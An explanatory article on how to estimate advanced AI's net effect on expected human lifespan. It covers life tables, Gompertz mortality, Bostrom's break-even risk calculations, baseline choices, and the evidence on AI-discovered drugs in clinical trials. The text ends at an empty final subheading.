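# Estimating the net effect of advanced AI on expected human lifespan

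## How expected lifespan is calculated

The net effect of advanced AI on expected human lifespan is the difference between how long people can expect to live if developers build AI far more capable than today's and how long they can expect to live if nobody does. Better medicine, fewer accidents and higher incomes would raise expected lifespan, while a catastrophe in which AI kills many people or everyone would lower it. An estimate of the net effect measures both the gains and the losses in years of life, using long-established methods from demography and health economics.

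Expected remaining lifespan is the average number of further years a person or population will live, weighted by the probability of each possible future. The calculation works the same way for a medical decision as for advanced AI. For example, a heart patient might live another 10 years without surgery and another 30 if an operation succeeds. If the operation kills a share p of patients, the expected remaining lifespan with surgery is (1 − p) × 30 years, which is more than 10 as long as p is below two-thirds. At a 10% risk of death it is 27 years, because one in ten patients dies in surgery and the rest live another 30 years on average.

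In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, to risky bypass surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the more common comparison. Surgery is the better model for calculating expected lifespan because someone who refuses to play roulette is unharmed, whereas people who forgo superintelligence go on dying of age and disease. About 170,000 people die each day from all causes. The analogy is imperfect because surgeons know how many earlier patients died, while superintelligence has no such record, and because individuals can't opt out of the risks of superintelligence.

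### Death rates and life tables

The raw material of any such estimate is the death rate, or hazard: the chance of dying within a year for someone alive at its start. For the United States in 2024, Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, put it at 0.39% at age 50 and 13.8% at age 90. (Demographers separate this yearly chance from the instantaneous rate behind it, but the two differ noticeably only in old age.)

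A life table lists death rates by age. To calculate life expectancy, one applies these rates age by age to an imaginary group, adds up the years its members live, and divides by the number of people who started. A rough calculation might start with 1,000 people on their 60th birthday. At the 2024 American rates, 11.9% of them die before 70, 24.4% of the survivors die before 80, 56.3% of those still alive die before 90, and 91.8% of the rest die before 100.

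| Age | Alive at this age | Deaths before the next row | Years lived before the next row | Remaining life expectancy | Official figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,000 | 119 | 9,405 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| 70 | 881 | 215 | 7,735 | 16.1 | 16.0 |
| 80 | 666 | 375 | 4,785 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| 90 | 291 | 267 | 1,575 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 24 | 24 | 53 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

In the first row, the 881 people who reach 70 live ten years each and the 119 who die live about five on average, which makes 8,810 + 595 = 9,405 years. The last row uses the official 2.2 years for people who reach 100. The rows total 23,553 years, or 23.6 for each person who started. This matches the official figure partly by luck. Past 90, more deaths occur early in the decade, so an average of five years is too high, but small errors in the other direction at younger ages cancel this out. Arias and colleagues avoid the problem by using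 single years of age.

Starting the same sum at age zero gives life expectancy at birth, which was 79.0 years. Starting it at a later age gives remaining life expectancy, which was 59.7 years at 20, 19.7 at 65 and 6.7 at 85. People often make the mistake of estimating remaining years by subtracting a person's age from life expectancy at birth. The result is too low because life expectancy at birth also counts people who died before reaching that age. The error is small at 30 (49 years instead of 50.3), but at 70 the subtraction gives 9 years instead of 16, and at 80 it gives a negative number, although people that age have 9.4 years left on average.

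These are all period figures, which describe an imaginary group that lives its whole life at the death rates of a single year. A cohort table follows real people born in the same year and requires a forecast of death rates for those still alive. For example, American period life expectancy fell between 2019 and 2021, mainly because of COVID-19, but no baby born in 2021 will face pandemic death rates for a lifetime. Period life expectancy tends to be lower than cohort life expectancy because death rates have mostly fallen in modern times, as the research publication Our World in Data notes. A period table is therefore a poor basis for estimating lifespans in a future without advanced AI, since medicine would still improve.

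### The constant-rate shortcut

Most models of AI and lifespan use a single yearly death rate, m, for everyone at every age instead of a life table. Expected remaining life is then 1/m years, just as it takes six rolls of a die, on average, to get a six. In continuous time, the share of people still alive after t years is e^(−mt), and the area under that curve, which is the average number of years lived, equals 1/m.

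Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m, at 2.5%, which gives 40 years of remaining life. He got 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. For life after a successful superintelligence, he assumes a death rate of about 0.07% a year, typical of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which gives roughly 1,400 years (1/0.0007). In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses a death rate of 1% a year, which gives 100 years of life, and supposes that AI might halve the rate, doubling the figure to 200.

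In *Can AI Do Formal Demography?*, Goldstein and Wachter (2026) call 1/m, the reciprocal of the death rate, the frozen-hazard life expectancy. It is the average number of years a person would have left if their death rate never changed. For an American aged 20 in 2024 it is 1,400 years, compared with 59.7 in the life table. For a 50-year-old it is about 257 years, compared with 32. Goldstein and Wachter also restate the result that actual remaining life expectancy exactly equals the average of the frozen-hazard figures at the ages at which people die. Most people die at ages when the death rate is high and its reciprocal is small, so a young person's frozen-hazard figure is almost useless for predicting how long they will live.

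A modeller can get round this by choosing m to match the right average, as Bostrom does with his 40 years, but the timing of deaths is still wrong. An average of 40 years implies that a constant 2.5% of people die each year. In reality, 170,000 people die each day out of more than 8 billion, which is about 0.75% a year. Most people alive today are well short of old age and decades from death, so a constant rate overstates how many would die during a short wait.

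### Gompertz's law

Death rates follow a J-shaped curve with age. In the American table, they fall steeply from 0.55% in the first year of life to 0.01% at age 10. They climb again in adolescence, mostly because of accidents, violence and other external causes, and grow exponentially in adulthood. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this exponential rise in 1825. Gompertz's law gives the death rate at age x as αe^(βx), where α sets the level and β sets how fast the rate rises with age. The rate doubles every (ln 2)/β years, which in practice is about 7 to 8 years.

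In the 2024 table, the yearly chance of dying grows about 35-fold between ages 50 and 90, which means it doubles every 7.8 years on average. Doubling takes closer to ten years for people in their sixties and just over six for people in their eighties. Our World in Data's *How does the risk of death change as we age* puts the risk for 80-year-olds at around ten times that for 60-year-olds, which would mean a doubling every six years, but in the 2024 table it is only 5.3 times as high. The rise slows at very old ages.

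If the death rate at age x is αe^(βx) and doubles with every D years of age, halving it at every age gives αe^(β(x − D)), the rate that people D years younger used to face. With a doubling time of 8 years, for example, a 60-year-old would face the old risk of a 52-year-old. The whole schedule of deaths moves later by one doubling time, and life expectancy at birth rises by about 7 to 8 years. Under a constant death rate m, life expectancy is 1/m, so the same halving would double it.

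The formula's prediction holds almost exactly for the real life table, which includes infant deaths and a hump in mortality around adolescence. Halving the hazard turns the share of people who survive to any age into its square root, so the share of Americans who reach 80 rises from 59% to 77%. Summing the new survival shares across all ages gives a life expectancy at birth of just under 87 years instead of 79. Older people gain less. An 85-year-old could expect to live about 10 more years instead of 6.7, roughly the same as a 79-year-old today.

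If the death rate were the same at all ages, cutting it by 1% would add 1% to life expectancy. At Swedish death rates for 1982, a 1% cut at every age would have added only about 0.15% for men and 0.13% for women, according to James Vaupel's *How Change in Age-Specific Mortality Affects Life Expectancy* (1985). The percentage shrinks as a population lives longer, because deaths become concentrated in old age, when a person saved from one cause of death soon dies of another. The gain in years shrinks less. In Vaupel's projections, death rates that fall by 1% a year at all ages add 12.5 years of life expectancy per century if β, the exponential rate at which mortality rises with age, is 0.08, and 8.4 years if it is 0.12.

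More generally, dividing death rates by k adds D × log₂k years. Cutting them by 90%, far more than medicine has achieved for old people, would add about 26 years. Doubling American life expectancy this way would require death rates at every age to fall about a thousandfold. Jones halves a death rate and gets 200 years instead of 100, but halving death rates from cancer, heart disease and every other cause would add only 8 years. Doubling requires medicine that flattens the rise in death rates with age. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years assumes this, with rejuvenation therapies keeping everyone at a 20-year-old's risk of death. An estimate can change by a factor of ten or more depending on whether it assumes that death rates fall by the same factor at every age or that they stop rising with age.

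### Lives, life-years, QALYs and money

Years of life are one of several measures of benefit, and the choice of measure can change which option ranks higher. Suppose a health ministry can fund one of two programmes. The first averts 1,000 deaths at age 85, and the second averts 200 deaths at age 20. The first saves five times as many lives, but the second saves more years of life. Americans have an average of 6.7 years left at 85 and 59.7 at 20, so the first programme saves 1,000 × 6.7 = 6,700 life-years and the second saves 200 × 59.7 = 11,940.

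A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life weighted by how good it is, with full health counted as one and death as zero. One way to find the weights is to ask people how much time they would trade for better health. A patient who would accept eleven months in excellent health in place of a year in their present state gives that state a weight of 11/12, or 0.92. Low weights for old age would shrink the first programme's benefit further, but old people may not agree with those weights. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year for excellent health, and the people who might have to decide for them underestimated this reluctance. QALYs also count health improvements that don't lengthen life. For example, a treatment that raises 1,000 people from 0.7 to 0.9 for ten years produces 2,000 QALYs.

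Economists often convert reductions in mortality to money using the value of a statistical life, which is the value per death averted implied by what people pay for small cuts in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death. Jones uses about that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which works out to $250,000 per year of life, about six times average yearly consumption. The ministry's ranking of the two programmes still depends on whether it values deaths averted or years of life gained. At $10 million per death, the programme for the old is worth $10 billion and the one for the young $2 billion. At $250,000 per year of life, the programme for the old is worth $1.7 billion and the one for the young $3 billion.

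The policy that saves the most lives can also save the most years of life. Goldstein and Wachter show this, with a proof that the AI model Claude found, for a vaccine that cuts everyone's risk of death by the same proportion. The years saved per dose depend on the death rate multiplied by remaining life expectancy, and under Gompertz's law this product rises with age. In the American life table it is 0.04 at age 20 and 0.53 at 85, so vaccinating the oldest first saves both the most lives and the most years. The two goals conflict when a treatment helps only after a delay, as cancer screening does, or carries risks that grow with age, as surgery does.

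A 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone shortens a 20-year-old's expected lifespan by 0.6 years and an 85-year-old's by about 25 days. A one-off cut in the present risk of death, like the vaccine's, instead adds the most expected time per person for the old. A lasting fall in death rates at every age adds more years for the young because they live under it for longer, but they also lose the most from a risk of extinction. A single average for the whole population hides these differences.

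All these measures add up effects on individuals, so a 10% chance of human extinction counts the same as an event certain to kill a random tenth of the population. Each person faces a 10% risk of death in both cases. Jones builds this equivalence into his model but acknowledges that many people feel the two should be treated differently. The disagreement is partly about whose lives matter. On the person-affecting view, which Bostrom adopts for his calculations, only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway matter. On the impersonal view, people who might exist in the future matter too, so the loss from extinction includes their lives as well as those of people alive now.

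## How long people would live without more advanced AI

Any estimate of AI's effect on lifespan depends on its baseline, the assumed future without the AI development in question. A modeller could assume no AI at all, AI frozen at its December 2026 level, or every kind of AI short of superintelligence. This choice can determine whether a medical advance counts as a gain from AI or as part of the baseline.

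Suppose, with invented figures, that the average person would live 46 more years without AI, 47 if AI stayed as it is now, 52 if developers kept improving it but stopped short of superintelligence, and 60 if they built superintelligence successfully. The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which building superintelligence leaves expected lifespan unchanged. As in the surgery example, it equals 1 minus the ratio of baseline years to years after success.

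| Baseline | Years left without superintelligence | Gain if superintelligence succeeds | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 46 | 14 | 23% |
| AI frozen at its December 2026 level | 47 | 13 | 22% |
| Everything short of superintelligence | 52 | 8 | 13% |

The outcome with superintelligence is the same in all three rows. Using a frozen baseline attributes to superintelligence five years that people could also have had from better but limited AI.

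The dangers included in the baseline also depend on which AI is ruled out. Bostrom points out that specialised AI systems could spread the ability to make bioweapons, or set off a major war, before anyone deploys AGI (AI that matches humans across virtually all cognitive tasks). A ban on superintelligence alone would leave those dangers in the baseline, while a freeze today would avoid many of them. He thinks that if death rates change dramatically around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, because new treatments need long trials and then time to reach most of the world.

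The right baseline is what would happen if the decision went the other way. If a treaty would ban only superintelligence, the baseline includes continued progress in narrower AI. If a ban would cover training any more capable model, the baseline is AI at its present level, although hospitals would still adopt existing tools and medicine would still advance by other means. Nobody can now choose a world without AI, so that baseline suits only studies of what AI has done so far. Bostrom compares superintelligence with a world that lacks it, but his estimate of 40 years of remaining life reflects present death rates and leaves out whatever narrower AI might add. He considers falling death rates separately.

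### Deaths today

The 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 62 million a year, though estimates differ by a few million. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025), part of the Global Burden of Disease study, puts the number of deaths in 2023 at 60.1 million. *World Health Statistics 2026* (World Health Organization, 2026) gives 61 million for the same year. *All countries*, a table from the French institute for demographic studies (INED), contains United Nations projections for 2026 that imply about 64 million. The number of deaths in each region below is its death rate multiplied by its population.

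| Region | Population (millions) | Deaths per 1,000 people | Deaths a year (millions) | Life expectancy at birth | Aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1,585 | 7.5 | 11.9 | 64.4 | 3.8% |
| Asia | 4,863 | 7.2 | 35.0 | 75.4 | 10.5% |
| Europe | 743 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 79.6 | 21.4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 672 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 76.2 | 10.5% |
| Northern America | 390 | 8.9 | 3.5 | 80.1 | 19.0% |
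| Oceania | 47 | 6.9 | 0.3 | 79.6 | 14.1% |
| World | 8,301 | 7.7 | 63.9 | 73.8 | 10.6% |

Europeans live 15 years longer than Africans, but Europe's death rate is about 50% higher because its population is much older. Life expectancy differs even more between countries than between continents. It is 86.7 years in Monaco and 55.0 in Nigeria, according to Visic's *Life Expectancy by Country, 2026*. If the whole world had Northern America's death rates at each age, global life expectancy would rise by about six years without any new treatments. Some of this gain will happen even without better AI, so it belongs in the baseline.

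Noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and dementia, caused 74% of deaths in 2023, up from 58% in 2000, according to WHO estimates summarised in Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart, killed about 9.5 million people. Dementia rose from the 19th most common cause of death to the fifth. People can expect to live 73.3 years, 62.8 of them in good health, so a baseline in QALYs is lower than one in years.

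Heart disease and stroke kill the most people, but disorders of newborn babies account for the most years of life lost, according to the GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators (2025), in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*. They put the average age at death at 63.4 worldwide, up from 46.8 in 1990. In sub-Saharan Africa it was 38.0 for women and 35.6 for men. These averages are much lower than life expectancy because they also depend on how many young people a population has.

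Figures on causes of death are less certain than figures on total deaths. WHO estimates that only about 12 million of the 61 million deaths in 2023 had a usable recorded cause. For the rest, researchers rely on surveys, interviews with relatives and statistical models.

### Official projections

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that global life expectancy will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. That gain of 4.1 years is about half the gain between 1995 and 2024. At the projected pace, life expectancy would reach about 84 by 2100, though the gains may well keep shrinking. Scherbov's *If 75 is the new 65* (2019) cites an earlier UN forecast that remaining life expectancy at age 65 will rise from 17 years to about 22 by 2100.

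Regional gaps in life expectancy are projected to narrow only slowly. The insurer Allianz (2023) reports UN projections for 2050 of 68.3 years in Africa, 84.0 in Europe and Northern America, and 87.0 in Australia and New Zealand. These come from an older set of UN figures, so they do not match the global projection exactly.

Deaths will also come later in life. The UN Population Division expects more than half of all deaths to occur at 80 or older by the late 2050s, compared with 17% in 1995. When medicine prevents a death, it will then add fewer years of life on average. The world's population will still grow, from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

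Our World in Data's *Life expectancy at birth, projections* (2024) explains that each value in the UN projection is the average of thousands of simulated paths. The UN fits its model to past life expectancy, and so assumes that mortality will keep improving, by whatever means. If AI-designed drugs keep the trend going, a modeller who adds their benefit to the UN figure counts it twice. The UN projection therefore doesn't correspond exactly to any of the three baselines. The UN also warns that projections to 2100 are highly uncertain, especially for single countries.

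### Is 40 years the right figure?

Bostrom subtracts the median age from life expectancy at birth to estimate the remaining years of life, which gives too low a result. For a 30-year-old, this method gives 43 years, while the statistics website GeoRank gives 48.0, based on the UN's life tables for 2026.

A better estimate averages remaining life expectancy over everyone alive, which can be done roughly with three age groups. The world's median age is a little over 30, and 10.6% of people are 65 or older. The table's figures for remaining life expectancy are approximations that fit the 48 years at age 30 and 17 at age 65.

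| Age group | Share of the world's people | Average years left | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 31 | 50% | 61 | 30.5 |
| 31 to 64 | 39.4% | 34 | 13.4 |
| 65 and over | 10.6% | 12 | 1.3 |
| Everyone | 100% | | 45.2 |

At present death rates, people alive today would live about 45 more years on average. Most of them will also benefit from decades of medical progress, which might add three to five years and bring the average close to 50.

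When death rates fall fast enough, the average number of years people have left can rise even as the population's median age goes up. Sanderson and Scherbov, in *Average remaining lifetimes can increase as human populations age*, propose measuring a population's age partly by how many more years its members can expect to live.

The correction matters more when the expected benefit from superintelligence is smaller. If success brings 1,400 years of life, the break-even risk is 97% with a baseline of 40 years and 96% with 50. Bostrom also considers a cautious case in which people have 60 years left after a success. The break-even risk is then 33% with a baseline of 40 years, 25% with 45 and 17% with 50.

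### Removing one cause of death

Demographers use a method called cause deletion to find how much a disease shortens lives. They recalculate the life table as if nobody died of that disease and leave every other risk unchanged. The gain in life expectancy is roughly the share of people who would have died of the disease multiplied by the average number of extra years they would live.

Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths, typically among people in their early seventies, who have about 15 years left on average. Eliminating it would therefore add about 0.2 × 15 = 3 years to average American lifespan. Ischaemic heart disease is the leading cause of death worldwide, at about 16% of deaths. If the people it kills would otherwise have lived another 12 years on average, eliminating it would add just under two years to average lifespan worldwide.

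Injuries kill fewer people than heart disease, but many of their victims are young. If 6% of people died of injuries and lost 35 years each, removing injuries would add 2.1 years to average lifespan, slightly more than removing heart disease would.

These gains are small because most people saved from one disease soon die of another. Even without cancer, roughly half of Americans who reach 80 would die before 90, compared with 56% now.

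Gompertz's law gives a second way to do the calculation. If a disease causes a share s of deaths at every age, removing it adds D × log₂(1/(1 − s)) years, where D is again the doubling time. With D at 8 years, removing a disease that causes 20% of deaths adds 2.6 years. Removing two such diseases adds 5.9 years, more than twice as much, because people saved from one no longer die of the other. Adding up separate estimates for each disease therefore understates the effect of curing them together. Noncommunicable diseases cause 74% of deaths worldwide, and removing that share of deaths at every age would add between 15 and 16 years.

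Cause deletion also has a bias in the other direction, because it assumes that people saved from a disease are as healthy as everyone else their age. But someone who would have died of heart disease often has diabetes or failing kidneys too, and so gains fewer years than the life table implies. Treatments that slowed ageing would avoid much of this problem by reducing many causes of death at once.

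### Wars, pandemics and other dangers

Death rates from an ordinary year leave out rare disasters, which would happen in some futures without advanced AI. COVID-19 is the best-measured recent example. WHO estimates that 22.1 million more people died between 2020 and 2023 than past trends implied, about three times the 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths that countries reported. The larger figure also includes deaths from unreported infections and from indirect causes such as disrupted health care.

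Global life expectancy fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 at the height of the pandemic, according to the UN Population Division. Because this is a period figure, it greatly overstates the loss to the average person. The 22.1 million people who died were about 0.28% of the world's population. If each lost 10 to 15 years, the average loss across everyone alive was 10 to 15 days. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) shows an even steeper fall, of around 3.8 years, between 1958 and 1960, when famine killed tens of millions of people in China.

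Disasters of this size barely change a baseline of 45 years, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could be far worse. With the three age groups above, a 0.01% chance each year of a catastrophe that kills everyone shortens expected remaining life by about seven weeks. A 0.1% chance each year shortens it by 1.3 years, and a 1% chance by more than ten years. Modellers can't estimate the actual chance from historical death rates, because no such event has ever happened, so they have to rely on judgement.

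Official projections are of little use for estimating how wars and pandemics would affect lifespan. The UN lists both among the events whose effects are difficult to predict, and it excluded the COVID-19 years when fitting its life expectancy model. Bostrom expects existential risk from sources other than AI to grow as new technologies appear, but he doesn't account for this in his 40-year figure.

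*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) shows that humanity without superintelligence is certain to die out eventually if the yearly risk of extinction never falls below some minimum above zero. At 0.01% a year, the chance of extinction within 10,000 years is 63%. This matters a great deal to someone who counts future generations, but much less to people alive now, who would lose only those seven weeks.

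Bostrom argues that a well-aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. This could add no more years than those dangers take off the baseline. If the baseline includes a 0.1% yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, removing that risk adds at most 1.3 years to a remaining life expectancy of about 45 years. Removing it would add more if people also lived much longer, because they would otherwise face the same yearly risk for centuries.

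## Lives gained from new drugs

AI could lengthen lives by helping to find drugs for diseases that medicine can't yet treat well. The gain depends on how many of those drugs work, how much longer patients live by taking them and how soon they become available. By the cause-deletion method, even a cure for all cancer would add only about three years to average American lifespan. A molecule designed today will probably not reach patients until the mid-2030s.

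### From target to patient

A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then adjust it until it is potent, reaches the right tissue and shows no obvious toxicity. After tests in cells and animals, the candidate goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000. A regulator then decides whether to approve it.

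The trial figures below come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Insilico Medicine, a biotech company that designs drugs with AI, estimated the time needed to find a molecule. The other rows give rough ranges.

| Stage | Usual duration | Share that moves on | What AI has changed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and finding a molecule | 2.5–4 years | Varies widely | 12–18 months in some projects |
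| Safety tests in animals | 1–2 years | Varies widely | Little |
| Phase 1 | Several months | 70% | Possibly a higher pass rate |
| Phase 2 | Several months to 2 years | 33% | No clear change |
| Phase 3 | 1–4 years | 25–30% | Too early to tell |
| Regulator's review | 6–12 months | Most | Little |
| Uptake by patients | Years, or decades in poor countries | | Little |

Multiplying the three trial rates shows that only about 6% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Companies also spend months between phases analysing results, raising money and recruiting patients.

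AI has clearly shortened only the first stage. Insilico took 12 to 18 months on average to find each of the 22 candidates it nominated between 2021 and 2024, and made and tested only 60 to 200 molecules per project. If Insilico's own comparison is right, AI saves one to three years per drug, but the company compared its projects with an industry norm, not with similar projects that didn't use AI.

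Saving two years at this stage brings a drug to patients two years sooner. If the drug would add 10,000 life-years for each year of use, the earlier start adds 20,000 life-years. A higher success rate in trials adds more life-years in the long run because it brings patients drugs that would otherwise never have reached anyone.

Trials are harder to shorten. A trial that measures lung function over a year takes at least a year, however good the AI that designed the drug. Better drugs could still make trials smaller and faster to recruit for. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many. But side effects that appear only after long use would take just as long to detect.

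### Success rates in trials

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) was the first published analysis of that question. By December 2023, 24 AI-discovered molecules had completed phase 1 trials and 21 had succeeded, a rate of 80–90%. The phase 2 success rate was about 40%, from an even smaller sample.

The phase 1 result looks impressive compared with the historical norm of about half that the economics publication ProMarket uses, but less so compared with the FDA's figure of 70%. Because the result covers only 24 molecules, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 70% to about 97%, so AI's advantage could be large or close to nothing.

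A molecule usually passes phase 1 if people tolerate it at a useful dose. That depends largely on its chemistry, and AI is good at designing molecules with the right chemical properties. In phase 2, even a well-designed molecule fails if blocking its target does nothing for the disease. A phase 2 success rate of 40% is about what the industry achieves without AI.

Jayatunga and colleagues also calculated that if these rates held in future and phase 3 rates stayed at their historical level, a molecule's chance of succeeding in all three phases would rise from 5–10% to about 9–18%, as quoted by Dimensions, a research-data company. Almost all of this increase comes from phase 1. The estimate therefore depends on those 24 molecules, and it assumes that the extra molecules that pass phase 1 would do as well in later phases as the rest.

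More recent forecasts rely on the same evidence. The investment-data firm PitchBook predicts that AI will "nearly double" the success rate of drugs entering trials, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. But PitchBook reports the same 80–90% phase 1 success rate for companies built around AI, so its forecast adds little independent evidence.

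As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some early candidates have failed, including one in phase 1 and another in phase 2a. There is no agreed definition of an AI-discovered drug. AI may have found the target, designed the molecule or only predicted how it would behave, and success rates depend on which of these count.

### Rentosertib

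Rentosertib, Insilico's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, provides the best test so far of a drug whose target and molecule both came from AI. The disease progressively scars the lungs, and patients survive an average of three to four years after diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't stop it. Insilico's software identified a protein called TNIK as a target, and the company had a candidate molecule about 18 months later.

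The phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who got what. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes that patients also kept taking their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in all groups. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

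The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml in those on placebo. The medical news site AJMC reports wide 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for placebo. By a rough calculation from these figures, the difference between the groups is 119 ml, with an interval from about −10 to 250 ml. The drug probably helped, but chance could explain the result.

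Each group had only about 18 patients, but the trial would have needed around 50 per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Zuojun Xu, who led the trial, said that larger studies would have to confirm the findings. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), an account by Xu's hospital, PUMCH in Beijing, reports that quality of life improved at the highest dose, but the investigators called those data "largely inconclusive".

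The phase 3 trial is much larger. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reports that 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will receive either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. This phase will therefore take about twice as long as the whole search for the target and molecule.

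Even if the trial succeeded, the drug's effect on lifespan would remain uncertain. The main outcome is the yearly decline in lung capacity, and the most important secondary outcome is the time until the disease gets worse. Both are probably related to survival, but a one-year trial of 320 people is too small and short to give a good estimate of how much the drug extends patients' lives.

### Zasocitinib and other late-stage drugs

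The computationally designed drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. In two phase 3 trials, 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. It also completely cleared the skin of more patients than deucravacitinib, a drug that acts on the same protein (36.5% against 13.9%; Campbell 2026, *EADV 2026*). The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027.

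Whether the drug counts as an AI drug is disputable. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it before the drugmaker Takeda took it on, combined machine learning with simulations of molecular physics to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and the drug's target was already known. The company's head of research avoids calling it the first AI drug to win approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so approval in 2027 would come about seven years later.

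Psoriasis rarely kills, so a drug for it will add few years of life, though it may add many quality-adjusted life years. Counting drug approvals is therefore a poor way to estimate AI's effect on lifespan.

Generate Biomedicines is testing GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each. The company used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly to its target and last longer in the body. Results are due in late 2028 or early 2029, according to the registry. There should be phase 3 results for several drugs by the end of the 2020s, though still too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

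### The bottleneck in testing

Drug discovery speeds up only as much as its slowest steps allow. If finding a molecule takes 3 of the 12 years between choosing a target and approval, an AI that did it instantly would still leave 9 years of work. A laboratory that can test 100 ideas a year gains nothing from having 1,500 to choose from instead of 150, unless AI also helps it pick better ones. If better selection raises the share of tested ideas that work from 5% to 10%, the laboratory makes ten discoveries a year instead of five with the same equipment.

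Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found signs of such a bottleneck. The study, by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. They also reported a shift towards safer questions, which in drug research could mean more molecules for familiar targets.

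Checking AI's output takes up some of the time it saves. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites Codreanu as saying that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time on checking. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but to confirm what a protein does, someone has to make it and test it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, says that so far automated equipment can handle mainly some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

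These are scientists' own impressions, and the survey used online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. It also covers all of science, and few respondents run clinical trials. But Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) takes a similar view, calling the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

### Optimists and sceptics

People who run AI laboratories tend to expect much faster progress. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, who says AI will "massively accelerate the pace of science". FutureHouse's system Robin identified a candidate treatment for a leading cause of blindness, doing in hours the reading and analysis that would take a research team weeks or months. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has forecast 50 to 100 years of biological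 progress in five to ten years. Many working scientists are also optimistic. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98% of surveyed academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though people who had signed up for such a plan were likely to think so.

ProMarket puts the cost of bringing one drug to market at roughly $2.6 billion, most of it spent on clinical trials and on drugs that fail in them. It argues that AI has so far made almost no difference at this stage.

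Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about trials. Jayatunga and colleagues reach their near-doubling without shorter trials or changes in regulation. PitchBook's forecast also requires development to become faster and cheaper. Decades of progress in a few years would require AI to choose much better targets and regulators to accept smaller trials or earlier evidence of benefit, such as changes in blood proteins. Sceptics assume that phase 2 success stays near 40% and approval rules don't change.

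New antibody drugs would reach poor countries more slowly than new pills because they are harder to manufacture. Rentosertib and zasocitinib are pills, which other companies can copy cheaply once patents expire. Antibodies such as GB-0895 are made by living cells in specialised factories.

The sceptics' case is stronger on timing than on success rates. The trials that Jayatunga and colleagues analysed had ended by 2023, so the molecules came from AI that is now several years old. Most molecules designed with 2026 models will not have phase 2 results until around 2030. If AI has become much better at choosing targets, the improvement would not yet be visible in trial records. But the newer molecules must still go through trials, so most of their benefits will come in the late 2030s or later.

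### How many life-years would twice as many drugs add?

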